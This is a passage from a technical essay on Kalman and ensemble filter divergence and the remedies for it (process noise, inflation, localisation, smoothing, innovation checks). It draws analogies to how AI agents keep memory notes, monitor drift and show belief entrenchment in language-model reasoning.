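| Using the first estimates | 3.68 | 0.70 |
| Ideal, using the true values | 3.05 | 0.69 |

The filter that used the older, less accurate values produced more accurate estimates, and its reported uncertainty was closer to its actual error. Huang and colleagues had set the sensor noise higher than is usual in practice to make the effect visible, so the gap would probably be smaller on a real robot. The result is still relevant to agents that use their notes to interpret new observations. If the notes change between two observations, the agent may mistake the difference between its two interpretations for evidence about the world.

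### Ensembles that judge their own spread

Weather forecasters face a subtler version of this problem. Carrassi and colleagues estimate that the state of a large forecasting model contains around a billion numbers, so a full covariance matrix would have a billion times a billion entries. An ensemble filter avoids building this matrix by running the model many times from slightly different starting points and using the spread among the runs as its reported variance. The filter calculates the gain from that spread, then applies it to the same runs.

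A limited number of runs gives only a rough estimate of the variance. Suppose the true variance before an update is 1, the measurement noise is also 1, and the ensemble's variance is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5.

| Ensemble's variance before the update | Gain | Reported variance afterwards | Actual variance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
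| Average | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

The ensemble's variance was right on average before the update but is too low on average afterwards. When the spread happens to be too wide, the gain is large and shrinks the spread sharply. When the spread is too narrow, the gain is small, but the spread was already too small. These errors don't cancel, and the resulting shortfall in variance tends to make the next gain too small.

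Peter Houtekamer and Herschel Mitchell called this problem inbreeding in 1998. They used a simplified three-level model of the atmosphere and simulated observations, so they knew the true state. To fix the problem, they ran two ensembles and used each one's spread to set the gain for the other. In their 30-day experiments, the spread came to resemble the actual error, except with the smallest ensembles. In the example above, using two ensembles raises the average reported variance to 0.54, which matches the actual variance, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate. An agent that uses a note to decide whether a new result is believable, and then revises the same note, is set up like a single ensemble.

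### Errors protected by avoided actions

In all of these examples, the filter keeps receiving measurements, even if it misuses them. An agent that has written "this tool fails" in its memory can stop calling the tool, and then it gets no new evidence about whether the tool works.

An agent can abandon a tool that usually works. Suppose a service fails at random on one call in five, and an agent gives up for good after three failures in a row. The chance that the first three calls all fail is only 1 in 125, but the agent keeps using the service until such a run occurs, which takes 155 calls on average. Given enough time, every agent with this rule abandons the service, even though it works 80 percent of the time. An agent that wrongly trusts a broken tool corrects its mistake, because it calls the tool and sees it fail. The errors that remain in a store are therefore likely to be underestimates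 of whatever the agent has stopped using.

Agents can underrate a tool on average even when every observation is unbiased and they count each one exactly once. Suppose many agents try a tool that is as good as a familiar alternative. Each trial gives a score equal to the tool's true quality plus noise with variance 1. Agents whose first score falls below the alternative's known quality never try the tool again. The rest try it once more and average their two scores. The half who left rate the tool 0.8 too low on average, and the half who stayed rate it 0.4 too high, so the average rating is 0.2 too low. More trials would correct only the ratings of the agents who stayed, because the others have stopped testing the tool.

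When a Kalman filter misses a measurement, its reported variance grows, because the prediction step still adds process noise. After a hundred missed readings, the variance has grown by a hundred times the process noise variance *Q*, so the next reading gets a large weight. An agent's note has no similar step to make it less certain over time. If a service's outages last two hours on average and are equally likely to end at any moment, the chance that one is still going a day later is about six in a million. But a note written on Monday that says "rates service is broken" reads the same on Tuesday.

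Better accounting of uncertainty won't solve this on its own. Covariance intersection has no effect if no new estimate arrives. Storing probabilities with notes, as Liao and colleagues propose in their BeliefMem system, helps only if those probabilities affect the agent's choices. An agent that is just 60 percent sure the exchange-rate service is down may still use the saved file every day, because the file is the safer choice for each individual report.

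The agent would have read the file without trouble whether the service was up or down, so a successful run doesn't change the probability that the service is down. If the agent counts each success as further support for avoiding the service, it grows more confident every day without observing the service again. A new call would take a few seconds, even if it timed out.

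## How engineers correct divergence, and what each correction costs

If a filter's gain has fallen too low, an engineer can enlarge the reported variance, give old measurements less weight, or set the gain directly. Each correction limits how much a long series of measurements can improve the estimate, so each makes the filter less accurate when the original model was right. These corrections help only while measurements keep arriving.

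### Adding process noise

Engineers usually start by raising *Q*, the process noise that the prediction step adds to the variance. This keeps the reported variance and the gain from shrinking to zero. For the constant-state filter, where *R* = 1, the gain *K* settles where *K*²/(1 − *K*) = *Q*, and the reported variance also settles at *K*. The table shows the results when the true state takes random steps with variance 0.01.

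| Process noise assumed | Reported variance | Actual error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Falls to zero | Grows without limit |
| 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 (correct) | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Assuming ten times too much noise reduces accuracy as much as assuming ten times too little. But too much makes the filter overstate its error variance by 60 percent, while too little makes it understate that variance by a factor of five.

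An engineer who knows only an upper limit for the noise can design the filter for that limit and, by Nishimura's guarantee, trust the reported variance as an upper bound on the actual error variance. Anderson and Moore describe this as a kind of worst-case design. They are less encouraging about choosing how much extra noise to add when the model is wrong in some other way, and they cite a pessimistic assessment of systematic attempts to do so.

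The guarantee covers only errors in the noise figures. If the state drifts steadily by 0.1 per reading, a filter that assumes process noise of 0.01 lags by 0.95 for as long as the drift lasts, while it reports a typical error of 0.31. Assuming more process noise would shorten the lag, but adding the rate of drift to the state as a second unknown is a better correction. This is one reason Fitzgerald warns that extra process noise "may or may not" correct divergence.

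### Inflation and fading memory

Covariance inflation multiplies the carried variance by a factor slightly above 1 before each measurement, for example *P′* = 1.1 × *P* in the prediction step. Fading memory gives old measurements exponentially less weight than recent ones. In a linear filter, the two are the same operation.

The constant-state filter shows why. Its variance update is new 1/*P* = 1/*P′* + 1/*R*, where 1/*P* measures how much evidence the estimate contains. When *R* = 1, each reading adds 1 to 1/*P*. Multiplying the variance by 1.1 before each reading divides all the evidence collected so far by 1.1, so a reading that is 24 steps old counts for about a tenth as much as the newest one.

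Anderson and Moore prove the equivalence for linear filters in general. They start from least squares, which finds the trajectory that best fits the starting guess, the measurements and the assumed motion. They multiply the penalties at step *k* by *α*²ᵏ, with *α* a little above 1, so that recent misfits count more than old ones. This is the same as running an ordinary filter with noise variances that all shrink by a factor of *α*² at each step. Rescaling the variances to undo that shrinkage gives the standard Kalman equations, except that the prediction step multiplies the carried variance by *α*².

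Inflation is equivalent to adding process noise of (*α*² − 1) × *P*. An engineer can't choose this amount directly, because it depends on *P*, the variance the filter has reached.

With a factor of 1.1, the constant-state filter's gain settles at 1 − 1/1.1, or 0.091. The extra noise settles at 0.0091, which happens to be close to the true process noise in the *q* = 0.01 column below.

| Inflation factor | Settled gain | Actual, *q* = 0.01 | Actual, *q* = 1 | Actual, constant state |
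|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.0099 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.0050 |
| 1.1 | 0.091 | 0.095 | 4.8 | 0.048 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 2.6 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

(*The settled gain is also the reported variance.*)

For *q* = 0.01, a filter with an inflation factor of 1.1 does almost as well as one with the correct model. It also responds much faster to sudden changes than one without inflation. When the room in the earlier example warms from 20 to 30 degrees, the estimate comes within one degree of the truth after 25 readings instead of 909.

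The last column shows that if the temperature never changes, the actual error variance stops improving at 0.048, which a plain average would reach with 21 readings. With full memory, it would be 0.0099 after 100 readings and would keep falling. A factor of 1.1 is far too small when *q* = 1. It stops the error from growing without limit, but the actual variance is about fifty times the reported one.

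Inflation has another drawback when measurements stop. If the thermometer fails for a hundred steps and the filter keeps inflating, its reported variance grows from 0.091 to about 1,250. Adding process noise of 0.01 at each step instead would raise it only to about 1.1. The inflated filter therefore discards almost all its earlier information about the room, even if the temperature hasn't changed.

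### A filter that rereads its own conclusion

Inflation can also fail to keep the gain up if the filter double counts. Suppose the constant-state filter takes its own estimate back in once per cycle, as if it were a new and independent measurement, and then inflates its variance before the next real reading. The rereading doubles the evidence total 1/*P*, the inflation divides it by the factor *λ*, and the real reading adds 1:

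new 1/*P* = (2/*λ*) × 1/*P* + 1

(This calculation extends the constant-state example and is not a published result.)

If *λ* is 1.1, the evidence total grows by about 82 percent per cycle and the gain quickly falls to zero. If *λ* is 2, the inflation exactly cancels the effect of rereading, so the filter behaves like an ordinary one with full memory, and its gain falls to zero slowly. The gain settles above zero only if *λ* is greater than 2, and its value is then 1 − 2/*λ*. The filter therefore needs a *λ* of 2.2 to reach the gain of 0.091 that it gets from a *λ* of 1.1 without rereading.

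Added process noise works better here because its size doesn't depend on the reported variance. Multiplicative inflation adds less as the variance shrinks, so a fixed *Q* eventually adds more than inflation does. Even so, as the previous section showed, a small *Q* only partly offsets the rereading. For an agent that rereads its conclusions several times between observations, the required inflation factor would double with each rereading. Stopping the double counting seems far more practical than compensating for it.

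### Windows, gain floors and adaptive noise

A filter can also drop old measurements completely after a fixed number of steps, rather than letting them fade. For the constant-state filter with *q* = 0.01, a window of about 17 readings works best, with an actual error variance of 0.11, slightly worse than with inflation. But after the jump to 30 degrees, the estimate comes within one degree in 16 readings, and after 17 it no longer depends on any reading from before the jump. Anderson and Moore suggest that a finite window may be the more powerful cure because of this hard limit, although exponential weighting is easier to use. The filter also has to store every reading in the window so that it can remove each one later.

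A cruder remedy is to set a lower bound on the gain. With a floor of 0.091, the constant-state filter uses its normal gains of 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/11, then stays at 1/11. Its estimates eventually match those of the inflated filter. But the floor doesn't correct the reported variance. If the filter keeps using the standard formula, (1 − *K*) × *P′*, that variance shrinks by a further 9 percent with every reading, although the actual error has levelled off. The formula is valid only for the gain the filter would have calculated itself.

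All these remedies require someone to choose a number in advance. Anderson and Moore consider adjusting the noise level during operation, based on the innovations, a significant refinement. If the filter's figures are right, the squared innovation should average *P′* + *R*. When it is consistently larger, the filter can increase *Q* to account for the excess. In the heating example, the first reading at 30 degrees gives a squared innovation of about 100, while *P′* + *R* is about 1. If the filter raised *Q* to account for the whole excess, its gain would be 0.99 and its estimate would move almost all the way to 30 at once.

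The filter would do the same if the room were still at 20 degrees and the thermometer had given one false reading. Averaging the innovations over many readings protects against this but makes the filter slower to react. Jeffrey Anderson's version, which *Data assimilation for estimating time-varying reproduction numbers* applies to epidemics, treats the inflation factor as an unknown quantity. The factor rises when forecasts repeatedly miss the observations by more than their stated uncertainty allows.

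Engineers can also restart the filter. *Particle Filters*, a tutorial on filters that represent the state by a set of weighted guesses, calls this the easiest way to recover from divergence. But engineers must first detect the divergence, and the tutorial notes that little has been written about how to do that. A restart also discards whatever the filter had estimated correctly.

### Carrying a bias without estimating it

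Extra process noise is a poor correction for a biased instrument. Suppose a thermometer has a constant error of unknown size, with a variance of 0.25 across thermometers of its type. If it is the only thermometer in the room, no number of readings can separate its error from the temperature, but an ordinary filter's estimated variance still shrinks with each reading.

Stanley Schmidt's modification, the Schmidt–Kalman filter, deals with this by including the bias in the variance calculation without trying to estimate it. Alongside *P*, the filter carries the bias variance *B*, which stays fixed, and the covariance *C* between the bias and the error of the estimate. The gain becomes:

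*K* = (*P′* + *C*) / (*P′* + 2*C* + *B* + *R*)

After each reading, the covariance *C* becomes (1 − *K*) × *C* − *K* × *B*. It turns negative because an instrument that reads too high also pulls the estimate up. As *C* falls, the gain *K* falls too, and the filter no longer processes further readings as if they could remove the shared error.

Suppose a filter estimates a constant temperature, and the starting guess and the measurement noise both have variance 1. After ten readings, the ordinary filter reports a variance of 0.09, but its actual error variance is 0.30. The Schmidt–Kalman filter reports 0.28, which matches its actual error variance. With more readings, its reported variance levels off near 0.24 instead of falling to zero.

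The estimate is only slightly better than before, but its stated uncertainty is now accurate, so the filter would give a second thermometer of a different type the right weight. The drawbacks are that someone has to identify the possible bias and give a reasonable figure for its size, and that the filter can't learn about the bias even when later data would reveal it.

### Inflation and localisation in weather forecasting

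Weather forecasters probably depend on these corrections more than anyone else. They use the spread of an ensemble of model runs as the reported variance, and this spread tends to be too small. Carrassi and colleagues write that without countermeasures, divergence is "almost systematic" in large geophysical systems. The standard countermeasures are inflation, which pushes the runs further from their average, and localisation, which limits how far an observation's influence extends.

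Localisation is necessary because a small ensemble contains chance correlations. In an example from Carrassi and colleagues, 20 runs represent 100 points along a line, and the true correlation falls off exponentially with distance. At points 50 steps apart, the true correlation is below 0.01, but with 20 runs, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.23, positive or negative. Even with 100 runs, the typical chance correlation would be 0.10.

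These correlations let an observation in one place change the estimate at a distant point, and reduce the reported variance there, even though the observation contains no information about that point. If the variance and the measurement noise are both 1, a chance correlation of 0.23 removes about 2.6 percent of the variance at the distant point. One such reading has little effect, but a hundred would remove most of the variance without adding any information.

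Covariance localisation multiplies each covariance by a factor that falls smoothly from 1 at zero distance to 0 beyond some limit. Another method updates each location separately, using only nearby observations. Both assume that distant places are nearly independent, so they also remove any real long-distance correlations. Piecing together local updates can also upset physical balances, such as the one between wind and pressure.

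Localisation leaves some sampling error, often enough of it to make the filter diverge in long runs, so forecasters usually need inflation as well. According to *Bayesian Methods for the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026), weather centres often use ensembles of tens to hundreds of runs and typically multiply the spread by 1.01 to 1.10. The examples above inflate the variance, which is the square of the spread, so the equivalent factors there are 1.02 to 1.21. The best value depends on the model, the observations and the size of the ensemble, and finding it means repeating experiments that take a lot of computing time.

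A popular alternative restores part of the spread that each update removes. If an update cuts the spread from 1.0 to 0.6 and the filter is set to restore half the loss, the spread returns to 0.8. Where there are no observations, the update removes no spread, so the filter restores none, which avoids the runaway growth described for the failed thermometer. *Reconstructing Rayleigh–Bénard flows from temperature-only measurements using the Ensemble Kalman Filter* (2026) uses a method based on this idea to infer the motion of a heated fluid. It reports that inflation was "unavoidable" because without it the ensemble tended to collapse and the filter relied too heavily on its own forecast.

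A filter can still understate its uncertainty after careful tuning. In *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues (2026) ran a forecasting system for a month with real observations, updating it every six hours. They compared an ensemble of 20 runs of a conventional physics model with one of 20 runs of GraphCast, a machine-learning model. They tuned the inflation separately for each ensemble and reached identical settings. Each ensemble's spread was still smaller than its actual error, which they attribute to the known bias in the ensemble update and to errors in the models. They consider this common in ensemble forecasting. The system ran stably all month and produced useful estimates.

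The forecasting model can matter as much as the settings. Toedtli and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Slivinski and colleagues in which a filter using only surface pressure observations was accurate with a physics model but diverged with machine-learning forecasts. In Toedtli and colleagues' own system, GraphCast supplied only the spread around an estimate that a physics model carried forward. It did at least as well as the physics ensemble, except near the top of the model atmosphere.

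### Catastrophic filter divergence

In ordinary divergence, the filter keeps producing plausible but wrong numbers. Ensemble filters can also fail by producing numbers that grow until the computer can't represent them. Gottwald and Majda (2013), in *A mechanism for catastrophic filter divergence in data assimilation*, traced this failure in a five-variable model, a simplified relative of the equations for the atmosphere. Their filter used six model runs and very accurate observations of one variable, with an error variance of 0.01.

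In one of their simulations the filter followed the true state well for about 10 time units, sometimes with an error smaller than that of the observations. Then it lost track, and for about three units its estimate was no better related to the truth than a random state of the system would be. Soon after that it blew up. They explain the failure in steps:

1. The six runs line up in about two directions, although the real system moves in a little over four dimensions. The ensemble's variance for the observed variable becomes too small, and its covariances with the other variables too large.
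2. The filter corrects each unobserved variable by the innovation times its covariance with the observed variable, divided by the observed variable's variance plus the measurement noise. If the covariance is 1, the variance 0.05 and the noise 0.01, an innovation of 1 moves the unobserved variable by about 17.
3. Such corrections put the estimate into a state that the real system would never enter.
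4. The model's equations pull it back so steeply that the step-by-step calculation becomes unstable.

All of these simulations included 5 percent inflation. It didn't prevent the failure, because it stretches the ensemble only in the few directions the ensemble already spans. Localisation suppressed the blow-ups, even though all five variables in this model really are correlated. An ensemble of 400 runs also avoided them, but Gottwald and Majda consider that impractically large. Accurate measurements made matters worse, as they did in the IBM engineers' spacecraft simulations, because less measurement noise leads to larger corrections.

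Tong, Majda and Kelly (2015), in *Nonlinear stability of the ensemble Kalman filter with adaptive covariance inflation*, designed an inflation rule that provably prevents this kind of failure. It monitors the typical size of the innovations across the ensemble (Θ) and the strength of the covariance between observed and unobserved variables (Ξ). When either exceeds its set threshold, the filter adds *c* × Θ × (1 + Ξ) to every variance, where *c* is a constant, so the correction grows with both quantities. Otherwise, the rule adds nothing.

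With this rule, the mean squared size of the ensemble provably stays bounded for all time, provided the real system loses energy in a way that keeps it from growing without limit. If the system also has enough random noise, the effect of a bad start fades exponentially. Earlier proofs had essentially required observations of every variable.

A bounded estimate can still be inaccurate. Tong and colleagues tested their rule on a five-variable model, using six runs and one observed variable. They ran 100 trials at each of several levels of turbulence. Their benchmark was a simple estimate based only on the latest observation and the system's long-run statistics.

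| Inflation | Blow-ups, moderate turbulence | Error | Blow-ups, strong turbulence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | – | 100% | – |
| Adaptive only | 0% | 8.6 | 0% | 24.5 |
| Constant only | 0% | 3.6 | 18% | – |
| Both | 0% | 3.6 | 0% | 11.9 |
| Benchmark | – | 7.0 | – | 12.9 |

The adaptive rule alone prevented every blow-up, but the filter was then less accurate than an estimate with no memory. Constant inflation alone made the filter accurate under moderate turbulence, but the filter could still blow up under strong turbulence. Combining the two worked best. Cutting the constant to a fifth of its original value reduced the combined filter's error under strong turbulence from 11.9 to 8.5, while the filter with constant inflation alone blew up in 42 percent of trials at that value. The adaptive rule is therefore most useful for preventing blow-ups, so that engineers can choose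 the constant for accuracy. It added only about 4 percent to the computing time.

### Re-estimating from stored measurements

The corrections so far change how a filter handles new measurements. An engineer who has kept the old measurements can also correct the model and reprocess them. After 1,000 readings with *q* = 0.01, the constant-state filter has an actual error variance of 3.3. Running the stored readings through a filter with the correct process noise immediately reduces this to 0.095. Without the stored readings, the corrected filter would start from the bad estimate and need about thirty new readings to recover.

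Stored measurements can also improve estimates of the past. A filter estimates Tuesday's temperature from readings up to Tuesday, while a smoother also uses readings from Wednesday onwards. With *q* = 0.01 and many readings on both sides, this roughly halves the error variance, from 0.095 to 0.050. Carrassi and colleagues describe a much larger application of the same idea, called reanalysis. Weather and climate centres reconstruct up to a century of past conditions from archived observations, using the best model and methods available when they do the reconstruction.

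The obvious drawback is the extra computation. A filter needs 1,000 updates for 1,000 readings, but one that starts over after each reading needs 500,500. That is trivial for a single temperature, but weather forecasters work with states of a billion numbers. They have to take in around ten million observations and typically have only three to six hours to produce a new estimate, according to Carrassi and colleagues. The results also take up a lot of storage. At eight bytes per number, an ensemble of 100 runs takes up 800 gigabytes for a single moment.

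An ensemble smoother can save storage by recording how each update combined the runs and later applying the same combinations to earlier states. For an ensemble of 100, this record takes only 10,000 numbers per update. The smoother then needs to store the full ensemble only for the times of interest, and can limit that to selected variables and places. According to *A Continuous-Time Ensemble Kalman-Bucy Smoother for Causal Inference and Model Discovery* (2026), the smoother shouldn't apply inflation on its backward pass if the filter used it on the forward pass, because the filter has already allowed for the sampling errors.

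Forecasters can also re-estimate the system's trajectory within a moving window. The iterative ensemble Kalman smoother repeatedly fits the trajectory to all the observations in the window and recalculates its approximations around each improved estimate. Carrassi and colleagues report that, in tests on small chaotic models, the smoother estimated both present and past states more accurately than the ordinary ensemble filter. Each round of fitting requires another run of the forecasting model over the window, and forecasters using this method can no longer reassess an observation once it has left the window.

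## Detecting overconfidence from prediction errors

In a simulation, where the true state is known, an engineer can detect divergence by dividing the squared error by the reported variance, as in the robot simulations. With one unknown, this ratio should average 1, but for the constant-state filter with *q* = 0.01 it averages 34.5 after a hundred readings. *Weak in the NEES?* (2018), a paper on tuning filters automatically, pairs this check with another that also works on real data because it needs only the innovations.

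### Three checks on the innovations

If a filter's model is right, its innovations average zero, are uncorrelated over time, and have the variance the filter predicts, *P′* + *R*. Anderson and Moore call a mismatch between these expected statistics and the observed ones the "prime indicator" of divergence.

An average other than zero means that a constant correction would improve the predictions. Correlation means that the filter has left information unused. To see why, let *V* be the actual variance of the prediction's error. After a measurement, the filter keeps a fraction 1 − *K* of that error and takes in a fraction *K* of the measurement's noise, with the opposite sign. The covariance between one innovation and the next is therefore:

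(1 − *K*) × *V* − *K* × *R*

This covariance is zero exactly when *K* has the correct value, *V*/(*V* + *R*). If the gain is too low, the covariance is positive, and several innovations in a row tend to fall on the same side. Anderson and Moore prove that for a settled filter with the right equations but possibly the wrong gain, checking as many time lags as there are unknowns is enough. With a single temperature, only the correlation between neighbouring innovations needs to be checked.

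Only the variance check detects when the assumed variances are all wrong by the same factor. If a designer sets the starting variance, *Q* and *R* all ten times too small, the gains are still correct and the innovations are still uncorrelated, but the squared innovations are on average ten times larger than predicted. Engineers therefore compute the normalised squared innovation, *d*²/(*P′* + *R*), which should average 1. When a filter measures several quantities at once, the matrix version should average the number of quantities. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) divides by that number, so the target is again 1, and interprets higher values as a sign of optimism or bias.

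The table shows the results of these checks for the constant-state filter after a hundred readings. The values are averages over many imagined runs, and the last column gives the check that requires the true state.

| Fault | Average innovation | Correlation of successive innovations | Normalised squared innovation | Squared error / reported variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
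| Random steps, *q* = 0.01 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.34 | 34.5 |
| Steady drift of 0.1 per reading | 5.1 | 0 | 27 | 2,500 |
| Thermometer reads 0.5 too high | 0.005 | 0 | 1.00 | 26 |

Steady drift is easy to catch because the average innovation moves outside its normal range after about twenty readings, when the estimate is only one degree behind the true value.

Random steps are much harder to detect. The typical error is six times the stated one, but each innovation also contains measurement noise with a variance of 1, which hides most of the excess. With *N* readings, chance alone typically moves the measured correlation by 1/√*N* and the normalised average by √(2/*N*). An excess of 0.25 in the correlation is twice the typical chance variation after about 65 readings, and an excess of 0.34 in the normalised average is twice its own after about 70. With that many readings, an engineer who set the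 detection limit at twice the chance variation would still catch the fault only about half the time.

A single accurate measurement can detect overconfidence better. Suppose a new thermometer has an error variance of 0.01. The filter predicts an innovation variance of about 0.02, but the actual variance is 0.36, so this one reading has about a 65 percent chance of falling outside the filter's 95 percent limits.

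None of the checks detects the thermometer's bias, because the estimate ends up too high by the same half degree as the readings. An engineer would need a different type of thermometer to find it.

### What happens when a filter discards surprises

Many tracking filters use a gate, a rule that rejects any measurement too far from its predicted value. This protects them from gross errors, but it also removes the largest innovations before anyone tests them. Barak Or (2025) calculated the effect in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*. For a two-dimensional position and a gate that accepts 95 percent of valid measurements, the normalised squared innovation averages 1.685 instead of 2, even when the filter's model is perfect. If the filter also picks the closest of two accepted candidates, the average drops to 0.91.

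For a single temperature, the same kind of gate lowers the correct average from 1 to 0.76. The overconfident filter in the table would then average about 0.86 instead of 1.34. An engineer who compared 0.86 with the usual target of 1 would conclude that the filter was slightly too cautious.

Adjusting the filter using such figures makes it worse. In 1,200 simulated runs of 120 steps, Or used a tuning rule that changed the assumed measurement noise until the accepted innovations came closer to the usual target. The rule settled on about 80 percent of the true noise value. This narrowed the gate, so the filter rejected 9.0 percent of valid measurements, compared with 6.4 percent at the correct setting. A target that allowed for the gate brought the assumed noise to within about 4 percent of the true value. The filter then passed the corrected innovation test, but its squared state error divided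 by the reported variance averaged 4.4 instead of the correct 4, so it was still somewhat overconfident.

An agent could distort its own record in the same way. If it dismisses tool results because they contradict its notes, and logs only the results it accepts, the log will contain few surprises.

### Why the test needs evidence from outside

An innovation is informative only if the measurement could have differed from the prediction. When a filter rereads its own estimate as a measurement, the two always match and the innovation is zero. Suppose the overconfident filter's log contains five such rereadings for every real measurement. The normalised average falls from 1.34 to 0.22, which makes the filter look extremely cautious. Anyone who monitors an agent this way has to separate new observations from text the agent wrote earlier.

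New measurements expose double counting. In the earlier example of a filter that rereads its estimate once between measurements, the estimate soon almost stops changing. Every later innovation is then off by the same amount, typically 0.58, and about twelve new measurements are enough to show that the average innovation isn't zero.

Written notes have the same weakness as rereadings. If an agent condenses three notes into a lesson and then checks the lesson against those notes, the lesson will agree with the notes even if they are false. Chen and colleagues found that a similar check, which admitted new records only if they fit the agent's existing ones, favored whichever account was already in the majority, even a false one.

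Checking a fact against its source can work much better. In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) had a model rate how well a text supported a fact extracted from it. The model rated each fact five times, and the fact was stored only if the average rating reached 0.7. Half of the candidate facts were false. On short synthetic texts, only 1.2 percent of the stored facts were false. On two sets of real conversations, the model checked facts against the agent's memory rather than the source text, and 34.1 and 36.7 percent of the stored facts were false, even though the experimenters had already put the correct facts in memory. The synthetic texts were also far easier to judge, so the source of the evidence probably explains only part of the difference.

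A source can itself be wrong. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested the consistency check from the A-MemGuard system with four families of models. The check rejected between 0 and 18 percent of false candidates, and it accepted some that their cited evidence supported.

### A runtime monitor for a reasoning system

Or has also adapted the innovation test to a system that reasons in steps and calls tools. Or (2026), in *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems*, used questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which an answer requires facts from several passages. At each step the agent searches for a passage and updates an internal state, a list of numbers that represents its current understanding of the question. The monitor works as follows:

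1. It treats the agent's current state as the prediction of what the next passage will be about.
2. When the passage arrives, an embedding model converts it into a list of numbers of the same kind.
3. The innovation is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are unrelated.
4. The monitor squares the innovation and divides it by a constant measured in normal runs. Or calls the result the innovation energy.
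5. The drift score is the average energy over the last three steps.

Or's method sets thresholds from normal runs, at the 90th percentile for the energy and the 95th for the drift score. A drift score above its threshold raises the alarm and starts recovery, in which the agent can switch to a fallback tool, change the weight it gives new evidence, or return to an earlier state. The agent counts as recovered when the drift score falls below 85 percent of the threshold.

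The main experiment had 120 episodes of 30 steps. From step 5 onwards, the search tool received a query for a different question, so it returned genuine but irrelevant passages. The monitor raised the alarm in 79.2 percent of episodes, on average 7.8 steps after the fault began. The agent recovered in only about three of those episodes (3 percent), and recovery took four steps on average. The test was also repeated with parts of the system removed and with evidence that arrived late.

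| Version | Episodes with an alarm | Recovered after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 79% | 3% |
| No return to an earlier state | 100% | 11% |
| No change in the weight of new evidence | 100% | 19% |
| No fallback tool | 78% | 0% |
| No recovery measures at all | 7% | 0% |
| Full system, late evidence | 79% | 12% |

Some of the alarms may be due to chance. Even without the fault, an agent would cross a 95th-percentile threshold on about one step in twenty, and Or reports no false-alarm rate for fault-free episodes.

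The 7 percent figure is more revealing because agents with no recovery measures received the same irrelevant passages but rarely triggered an alarm, having adapted to them. Or's normal gain is 0.35. If the state moves 35 percent of the way towards each passage, only about 12 percent of the original state remains after five wrong passages, and the sixth is hardly surprising. In a separate measurement, Or tracked the distance between the current state and the original question. These agents ended far from the question even though their drift scores stayed low.

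This happens because the monitor compares the evidence with the agent's internal state, not with ground truth. A large innovation shows that the two disagree, but either could be wrong. In this experiment the agent's state was on topic at first and the evidence was wrong, whereas an agent with a false note has the opposite problem. The definition of recovery has the same limitation. Agents recovered most often without any control on the weight of new evidence, which Or attributes to aggressive adaptation, but some of them may just have got used to the wrong passages. No agent recovered without a fallback tool, so changing the agent's internal state apparently wasn't enough while the search tool kept returning the wrong material.

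### Predictable changes of mind

Another test needs neither measurements nor correct answers. It uses the martingale property, a rule of probability under which a rational reasoner's expected future belief must equal its present one. Someone who is 60 percent sure today and expects to be 70 percent sure after thinking it over should already be 70 percent sure.

Suppose an agent gives a 60 percent chance that its exchange-rate service is down. A call always fails if the service is down, and fails one time in five if it's up. The chance of a failed call is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 68 percent. A failure would raise the belief to 88 percent, and a success would lower it to zero. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by their chances, is exactly 60 percent. The rule requires only that the average change be zero. Here a rise is more likely than a fall, but the fall would be larger, so the common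 summary that a rational reasoner can't predict the direction of its own change of mind isn't strictly correct.

A correct Kalman filter for a constant temperature follows this rule because each change in its estimate equals the gain times an innovation, and the innovations average zero regardless of earlier measurements. If the innovations are correlated, the filter breaks the rule because past corrections predict the next one.

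He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the rule into a test for language models. They collected a model's reasoning on many questions and had a separate model, GPT-4o, act as judge. The judge read the reasoning and assigned a probability to the answer before the first step and after each later one. They then fitted a straight line:

change in belief = *M* × prior belief + constant

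The slope *M* is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, for example, a belief that starts at 80 percent gains on average 5 percentage points more per step than one that starts at 30 percent.

They tested six models that newer ones have since overtaken: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The questions came from two forecasting sites, a forum where people invite others to change their view, and the review process of a machine-learning conference, where the model had to decide whether to accept a paper. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. Some were told to defend their existing belief, some were told to question it, and some were given neither instruction.

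With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for the discussion forum. These effects occur at each step, so they can add up. If beliefs of 50 percent don't change on average, a belief of 70 percent would reach about 74 percent after five steps in forecasting and about 83 percent on the forum. The instruction to think critically made little difference. The overall average was 0.072 with it and 0.075 with no instruction. Debate helped more, at least in forecasting, where none of its 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

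Errors by the judge probably don't explain the positive scores. If the judge's first figure for a question is too high by chance, the later figures will tend to be lower, which pushes the slope below zero. Five other sets of ratings, three from models and two from people, correlated with GPT-4o's at between 0.72 and 0.88, though each human check covered only about twenty problems.

However, a positive score doesn't show which belief was wrong. Suppose a model initially assigns a probability of 60 percent to events that happen 80 percent of the time, and 40 percent to events that happen 20 percent of the time. If reasoning moves these estimates to 80 and 20 percent, the score is strongly positive, but the model has become more accurate because its first estimates were too close to 50 percent.

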